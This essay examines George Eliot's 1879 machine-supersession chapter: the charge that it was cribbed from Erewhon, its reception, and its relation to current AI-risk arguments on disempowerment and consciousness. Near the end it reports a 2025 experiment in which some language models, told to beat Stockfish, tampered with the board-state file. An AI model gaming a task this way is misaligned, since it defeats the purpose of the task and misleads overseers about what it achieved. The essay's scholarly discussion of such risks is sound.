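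Butler also offers a drastic remedy, which the Erewhonians carry out. Theophrastus never suggests stopping the inventors. He expects machines to supersede humanity, and he treats this as unwelcome but unavoidable.

Eliot comes closest to Butler in what Trost says. His claim that machines are "the slaves of our race" is the objection about servants that the professor answers, and his "When we cease, they cease" closely matches a line in the 1863 letter, "were mankind to cease, the machines would be as badly off or even worse". *Erewhon* has the idea but not this wording, and Eliot is very unlikely to have read a Christchurch newspaper of 1863, so the match is probably a coincidence. She also did not need Butler for the idea that machines extend the body, because in 1855 her friend Spencer had described measuring instruments as artificial extensions of the senses and tools as extensions of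 the limbs. Small compares the chapter with an 1877 book by the German philosopher Ernst Kapp, who treated tools as projections of human organs, though no record shows that Eliot owned or discussed it.

A passage on railway whistles is harder to explain away. In *Erewhon*, the professor says that an engine hears another's whistle only through its driver's ears and would be deaf without him. He then imagines machines that do their own hearing and have "a speech as intricate as our own". In Eliot's chapter, Trost calls instruments "deaf and dumb bringers of reports which we decipher", and Theophrastus answers with machines whose doings are as complicated as human language and its "intricate web" of effects. The objection and the reply come in the same order in both books, which makes this passage the best place to start an argument that Eliot had read *Erewhon*.

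### "A most barefaced crib"

Eliza Savage, a close friend of Butler's who worked at a ladies' club in London, was the first to accuse Eliot of copying him. On 24 September 1879 she wrote to Butler that nobody at the club, herself included, could read *Theophrastus Such*, though they had kept it for four weeks. The only readable bit, she said, was "a crib from Erewhon", and "a most barefaced crib". In the same letter, which Jones prints, she congratulated him on having given George Eliot "an opportunity for helping herself, greatly to the advantage of her readers". She did not name the chapter, but "Shadows of the Coming Race" resembles *Erewhon* more closely than any other chapter in the book.

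Savage offers no particulars, and she often accused people of plagiarism for fun. In April 1880 she told Butler that Wordsworth had taken the end of "She dwelt among the untrodden ways" from the biblical account of the disappearance of Aaron. Butler noted that he could not see what she meant. In June she accused Butler himself of passing off her idea for a book about Italy as his own. These accusations make her a poor witness, though they do not prove that she was joking about Eliot, whose chapter does resemble *Erewhon*. The critic U. C. Knoepflmacher (1965) also doubted her motives. In *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Taylor and Dorin refer to his discussion and describe her intentions as perhaps "somewhat convoluted".

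Butler believed her, or had reached the same conclusion himself. Taylor and Dorin cite a letter of 10 June 1880 and a notebook entry headed "George Eliot" as evidence that he thought Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*.

By then he had some reason to suspect eminent people of treating him unfairly. In November 1879 Darwin had published an English translation of an essay on his grandfather, Erasmus Darwin, by the German writer Ernst Krause. The essay ended with a sneer at anyone who wished to revive Erasmus Darwin's system, which Butler took as an attack on his own recent *Evolution Old and New*. The preface described the essay as an accurate translation of an article printed that February, before Butler's book came out. Butler sent to Germany for the article, learned enough German to read it, and found that it did not contain the sneer. He decided that Darwin had deliberately concealed the revision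 and said so in the *Athenaeum* in January 1880. He never learned the explanation that Darwin's son Francis gave Jones, which was that Darwin had written a sentence saying Krause had enlarged the essay, but had accidentally struck it out in proof. The text had been altered, as Butler said, but he was wrong about the motive. The episode has no direct bearing on Eliot, but it shows Butler inferring dishonesty from a comparison of texts, as he also did with her.

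No known letter, diary entry or library record shows that Eliot or Lewes read *Erewhon*, but that proves little. Small makes the same allowance for Kapp's book, noting that its absence from the catalogue of the couple's library does not show that they never owned it. Eliot probably at least knew that *Erewhon* contained a joke about machines taking over, because the book was well known. Its first edition sold out in about three weeks, and Butler thought that an early review in the *Pall Mall Gazette*, for which Eliot and Lewes had both written in the 1860s, had helped it succeed.

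*Babbage Meets Darwin* makes the fullest case that Eliot could have written the chapter without *Erewhon*, since her reading, her friends and her life with Lewes had already given her everything she needed. This is a good argument, but Taylor and Dorin's early date for the chapter makes it look better than it is. If Eliot had written the chapter in 1869, she could not have copied a novel published in 1872. But she almost certainly wrote it in 1878, so she had six years to read the novel first.

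Others had come upon parts of the idea. In *Natural Theology* (1802) William Paley, the clergyman who argued for God's existence from the design of nature, asked his readers to imagine a watch that could produce another watch. Disraeli, in his novel *Coningsby* (1844), called the sight of "machines making machines" the mystery of mysteries. Alfred Marshall went much further in "Ye Machine", a paper he read at Cambridge in about 1867. He asked how much of the mind a mechanism could account for, drawing on the psychologist Alexander Bain, on Spencer, and on Charles Babbage's calculating machines. Taylor and Dorin describe how he gave his machine of wheels and bands a second level of circuitry, a "Cerebrum", so that it could work through future events before acting. It might then learn language, arithmetic and geometry. Because it could make others like itself, "like Paley's watch", natural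 selection might in time give its descendants sympathy and a moral character. A very powerful machine might discover laws unknown to us and "set to work to dig for its own coal".

Marshall's machine reproduces without a partner and finds its own fuel, so in these respects it is closer to Eliot's machines than Butler's are. Eliot is unlikely to have heard of it. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick belonged to the club where Marshall read his papers and later knew Eliot, but nothing suggests that he mentioned the machine to her. Marshall could in principle have seen Butler's article in the *Reasoner*, so we can't be certain that he had the idea independently, though his purpose and design have little in common with Butler's.

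Butler himself provides a better example. Once readers knew that the anonymous *Erewhon* was not Bulwer-Lytton's sequel to *The Coming Race*, some suspected Butler of plagiarising that book. In the preface to his second edition, Butler explained that he had nearly finished *Erewhon* before the first advertisement for *The Coming Race* appeared. When he read it, he was surprised by "the many little points of similarity between the two books", given "their entire independence", but he did not allow that the same thing might have happened to Eliot.

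Eliot may have been alluding to *Erewhon*, rather than copying it or inventing her machines independently. In a note, Taylor and Dorin concede that this is possible, "and perhaps likely", since she built *Impressions* out of allusions. They also report a more elaborate suggestion by the critic Marc Redfield (1996), who asks whether Eliot, by taking her title from Bulwer-Lytton and her machines from Butler, was deliberately plagiarising a supposed plagiarist. The book gives this some support. In an earlier chapter, "The Wasp Credited with the Honeycomb", Eliot mocks a man who respects property in everything except ideas, and in the dialogue Trost asks "Whose premises?" and is told that they were "flying about in the air". But Redfield's version requires Eliot to have expected readers to remember a mistake about authorship that was corrected seven years earlier, when Butler was named as the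 author. A plain allusion is easier to believe. It would explain the exchange about deafness and speech, and also why she left out the collective breeding, the tame humans and the destruction of the machines, which someone copying *Erewhon* would have wanted.

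## How the chapter has been read, from 1879 to the AI debates of 2026

If Eliot was alluding to *Erewhon*, two of her most prominent reviewers missed it. The Spectator and the Athenaeum both reviewed *Impressions* on 7 June 1879, and neither review mentions the machines. The Spectator's *George Eliot's New Book* quoted long passages on flattery, bad temper and the Midland landscape, but admitted that the book had "greatly disappointed us". It blamed Theophrastus, whom it called a "very superfluous" bachelor with Eliot's own opinions in a "slight change of costume". Many later readers have also assumed that Theophrastus speaks for Eliot. That assumption matters more for this chapter than for the others, because it would mean that she was predicting the end of humanity and perhaps welcoming it.

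The Athenaeum's reviewer was the young critic Joseph Jacobs, who had defended Eliot's novel *Daniel Deronda* in print and had called on her at home. He reprinted the review in *George Eliot, Matthew Arnold, Browning, Newman* (1891). He thought science had spoiled her as an artist and that in these sketches "life has fled under the scalpel". He also measured her sentences, which averaged about eight lines, with one running to twenty-two. Oddly, he passed over "Shadows of the Coming Race", in which a man uses scientific language to predict human extinction. Had he discussed it, he might have noticed that Eliot was mocking much the same thing he complained about.

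The Saturday Review was kinder, but found only that the book did not detract from her reputation. An anonymous critic in The Westminster Review, the quarterly Eliot had once edited, began by calling *Theophrastus Such* "a very difficult book to review". Eliza Savage, in accusing Eliot of copying, paid the machines more attention than the Spectator or the Athenaeum did.

The book's reputation then declined along with its author's. By 1891 Jacobs was writing that Eliot's reputation was suffering because she was "the literary voice of Darwinism", and Darwinism had failed to solve the problems her generation expected it to. He had already said in his obituary of her that *Impressions* would never have much more than a "pathological interest". Nancy Henry published a new edition in 1994, and D. J. Enright published a new paperback edition in 1995. The Eliot scholar Rosemary Ashton reviewed the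 two together.

### Was Eliot serious?

Writing in 2015, the critic James Buzard thought the irony had stopped by the time Theophrastus reaches the fowl on the horseman's saddle. He suspected Theophrastus, "and perhaps Eliot too", of wishing that the horseman would ride faster towards "the obsolescence of self-important humanity".

Small quotes him and agrees that the chapter is ironic, but disagrees with him about Eliot. She reads it as a parody of both speakers, who want to win the argument but don't reason well. Trost's example of the higher life is reading the vortices behind epic poems. Theophrastus longs for clean, exact machines, but the conversation is full of bodily noises. He "vents" his notion, and Trost grumbles and speaks through his nose. Even the imaginary machines are not very clean, since they give off "effluvia".

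Small is right that a character's disgust with humanity is not evidence that his author felt it too. But Eliot may have shared some of the fear even while mocking how people express it. She also does not treat the two men quite equally. Theophrastus gets nearly all the good lines and the last word, while Trost ends up spluttering. We cannot tell from the chapter alone what she thought.

A letter Eliot wrote on 10 December 1874, which Cross printed in his biography, is more helpful. She was writing to Mary Ponsonby, the wife of Queen Victoria's private secretary. Ponsonby's studies had led her to see human life as a play of material forces, and she found this paralysing. Eliot asked whether this "hideous fatalism" had ever stopped her from taking a bath and, if not, why it should stop her from doing her duty. She wrote that molecular physics is a bad guide to what is specifically human, because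 it has to leave that out. Pain and relief, love and sorrow, she argued, have their own history "over and above the swing of atoms".

Eliot uses the bath in the letter as she uses the train in the chapter's closing disclaimer, to judge a belief by whether anybody acts on it. Theophrastus does what she had warned Ponsonby against. He describes people as combinations of movements, leaves their feelings out of the explanation, and ends by imagining a planet where no feelings are left.

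This also strengthens Ian Duncan's view that the chapter inverts Tyndall's science. In August 1874, at the Belfast meeting where Huxley lectured on automata, Tyndall said that he saw in matter the "promise and potency" of all life on earth. Eliot wrote to Ponsonby less than four months later. In the chapter, matter produces life, as Tyndall said it could, but then goes on without it. In Duncan's reading, the satire's main target is a way of describing people, and Eliot uses machinery to attack it.

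The letter is about morality, though, not machinery or jobs. It shows that Eliot rejected the gloom Theophrastus draws from the automaton theory, but she may still have worried about what would happen to people "not fit for the highest" work. That worry appears at the start of the chapter, before the conversation becomes wild.

Small reports Henry's finding that the last two chapters were originally in the opposite order, so that *Impressions* would have ended with the machines. Eliot swapped them, and the book now ends with her defence of the Jews' attachment to their own history. In that essay Theophrastus fades out and she seems to speak for herself, insisting that nobody can build a theory of human well-being while ignoring "the influences which have made us human". This would be a strange ending for a writer who wanted machines to replace humanity. Most likely, Eliot neither hoped for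 supersession nor expected it, but she worried about work and expressed that worry in a satire on scientific talk.

### A forecast of the argument

To test her view that Eliot foresaw the debate better than the machines, Small turns to the historian Aaron Benanav, who in 2019 listed four beliefs common in what he calls "automation discourse":

- machines are already putting people out of work;
- present advances mean that a largely automated society is close;
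- automation ought to free everyone from toil, but may be a nightmare where most people must work in order to live;
- only a universal basic income can prevent the disaster.

Small finds all of these beliefs in the chapter except the one about basic income. The second fits Theophrastus's leap from the coin-weigher very well, but the first fits less well than she suggests. The writers Benanav discusses think that the displacement has begun, whereas Theophrastus fears for "the coming ages" and mentions nobody who has lost a job to the coin-weigher. On the third, Small observes that most writers on automation mix hope with fear, while Eliot gives the hope to one man and the fear to the other and has them argue. Theophrastus never asks who will pay for the idle, though he apparently assumes they will be well fed, since he expects them to suffer from "fatty" degeneration.

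A comment under *Shadows of the Coming Race 1879* supports Small better than her own comparison does. Trost tells Theophrastus that he would think differently if he "had once understood the action of any delicate machine". The commenter compares this to a reply that people worried about AI get today, that anyone who actually trained models would see that the risk isn't real. Neither reply answers the worry, because knowing how a present machine works is not enough to know what a later one will do.

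### The rediscovery

Taylor and Dorin complained in 2018 that people who discuss the future of AI seldom look back past the first digital computers of the 1940s and 1950s. In their history of self-reproducing and evolving machines, they discuss Eliot in one paragraph, between Alfred Marshall and E. M. Forster. The later stories they describe help show what is unusual about hers. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which brought the word "robot" into English, the robots rise against their masters after a scientist gives some of them the capacity for pain and irritability. In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), the last two people alive console themselves that the machines are "the children of men" and will go on. Theophrastus's machines can be dangerous without having feelings, and because they are not conscious, they offer little comfort as humanity's descendants.

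Nobody has found evidence, such as an acknowledgement of Eliot, that the chapter influenced later writers on AI risk. Butler did influence such writers. Forster acknowledged a debt to him, and the computing pioneer Alan Turing referred to *Erewhon* in a 1951 talk when he said that machines might eventually take control.

The way the chapter reached LessWrong, where people have discussed AI risk for many years, is also evidence against its influence. The person who first posted it there had read several of Eliot's novels without suspecting that she thought about such things. One reader searched online for a few of its sentences to make sure that it was not a recent blog post in an old style. Gross (2025) reports in *AI Doomerism in 1879* that he came across it independently while reading *Impressions*. People this interested in AI risk can hardly have got their ideas from a chapter that was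 new to them.

Some of the new readers again confused Theophrastus with Eliot. The commenter who enjoyed Trost's jibe calls the dialogue "Evans-vs.-Trost". *Babbage Meets Darwin* refers to the bachelor narrator as "she" and says the chapter expresses a fear that scientists fail to see the long-term consequences of their work. Theophrastus does expect inventions to have unforeseen results, but he blames nobody for them.

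Gross's post started a long argument about what such an early forecast proves. One commenter saw a difficulty for people who think AI doom is likely. If somebody could foresee it in 1879, the commenter argued, the case for it cannot depend much on technical knowledge of deep learning, the method behind current AI, and perhaps depends on an old feeling that cold, unconscious machines are bad and living things good. Another commenter replied that Leonardo da Vinci believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, and that this has no bearing on the Wright brothers' reasons. The same person pointed out that one could use the argument against optimists, since Victorians must also have said, as Trost does, that tools are always subservient to man.

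The sceptical commenter then explained that the criticism was aimed at people who call doom probable, since almost anyone can grant that it is possible. The defender of the Wright brothers partly agreed, and thought that arguments a Victorian could follow might justify a probability above 5 per cent, but that a probability above 50 per cent would also require technical facts.

The chapter is weaker evidence for the sceptic than this exchange assumes. Theophrastus presents machines superseding humanity only as a possibility, and his machines lack the feature that worries most modern pessimists. A reply in *AI Doomerism in 1879* explains the view of two of these pessimists, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They think that for AI to go well, somebody would need a detailed theory of how to put human values into a form that machines can pursue, and that deep learning is on course to produce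 superhuman machines without one. They think intelligent aliens who had evolved naturally would be dangerous for much the same reason. This argument has nothing to do with disliking machines, and Eliot did not anticipate it. But the sceptic is right that it does not depend on the details of deep learning, because Yudkowsky was already making a large part of this argument before deep learning became dominant in the field.

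### Losing a world that no longer needs us

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, is a closer modern match. It argues that people could lose control of the future without any machine rebelling. Economies and governments have served human interests reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the influence that this need gave them. Anyone who tries to slow the process falls behind competitors who do not.

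Trost relies on the same need when he says that machines cannot supersede us because "they depend upon us". If Kulveit and colleagues are right, he has correctly identified what protects people but is wrong to think it permanent. Theophrastus is then right to ask about machines that need less and less tending, and his parliament of instruments is a fair picture of a state that no longer needs its citizens.

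The modern argument is better than his in one important way, because it does not require people to degenerate. Healthy and clever people can lose their influence if nobody needs their labour or has to ask their consent. Trost could still answer that people will keep their votes and property, and will have AI to act for them. This is the extension view again, and it may hold for those who own a lot of AI. For everyone else, it depends on institutions continuing to respect claims they no longer have a practical reason to respect.

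*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, addresses another weak point in Theophrastus's argument, which relied on machines that reproduce by budding. Hendrycks argues that variation and inheritance can arise when companies and armies copy the AI systems that work best, change them a little and drop the others. Butler had seen in 1863 that people do the selecting, and Hendrycks adds that competition may lead them to select badly, in favour of systems that deceive people and gather power. One objection is that breeders have also produced very gentle dogs. Hendrycks would reply that breeders could take their time, while firms in a race cannot. How much this difference matters depends on whether governments can slow the race.

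Trost's most specific claim is that each new machine "needs a new appliance of human skill to construct it". This was true in 1879 but is now only partly true of AI. By late 2026 AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. People still decide what to build, and they still run most of the mines, chip factories and power stations that AI needs. So machines still depend on people, but the skill of building them, which Trost thought would always have to be human, has been among the easier ones to automate.

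He also said that new machines often need "keener-edged faculties" to read their results. This claim has held up better, since checking AI's work becomes harder as AI does more of it. But people are the ones who need the checking done, because the machine will run whether or not anybody understands its output.

### Nobody there

Readers today often connect the chapter's last vision with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 image of a Disneyland without children, a civilisation full of technical marvels with nobody to enjoy them. The blog post *Victorians warn us about AI* compares the vision with John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill imagined automatons in human form that built houses, fought battles, tried court cases and said prayers. He thought it would be "a considerable loss" to exchange people for them, however well they did the work, because it matters what sort of beings do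 it. Theophrastus describes the same exchange but calls it an advantage, and Mill's objection answers him better than anything Trost says.

Researchers still disagree about whether AI would be unconscious. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues assumed that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, and compiled a list of indicators of it from the leading scientific theories. They judged that no AI system of that time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these indicators. The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects their assumption. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, particularly on how a living body continually maintains and regulates itself.

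Seth's view supports Theophrastus when applied to present-day AI, since a language model does not feed itself or repair its own tissues. The machine in the chapter, however, finds and assimilates material "to supply its own waste", which is close to a definition of metabolism, and then reproduces. If life is what matters for consciousness, such a machine is a much better candidate than anything running in a data centre. Seth's account therefore makes it harder for Theophrastus to claim that machines could live without us and still probably feel nothing.

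### What the machines do not want

The chapter differs most from current writing on AI risk in that Theophrastus's machines have no goals. Modern pessimists fear that AI will pursue, consciously or not, an aim that we gave it by mistake or that it picked up in training, and that we will be in the way. They don't suppose that it will hate us, and Theophrastus's machines bear no animosity either. In the chapter, people lose a competition, and neither speaker asks what the machines were built to do, so the possibility of a fault in their design never comes up.

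Theophrastus does not consider deception either. He expects machines to replace human sloppiness with "infallible exactness", and his model is the coin-weigher, whose "rigorous justice" he admires. It would never pass an underweight sovereign to look efficient, but some AI systems do the equivalent. A commenter under *AI Doomerism in 1879* mentions a 2025 experiment in which the group Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program much too strong for them. Some of the models tampered with the file that recorded the position.

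Theophrastus offers no remedy, though at the beginning he is "tempted to desire an occasional famine of invention" for the sake of people whose humble jobs would disappear. He has dropped the idea by the time he discusses human extinction. He only hopes that inventors will sometimes run out of ideas, whereas campaigners who now want a pause in AI development ask governments to impose one.
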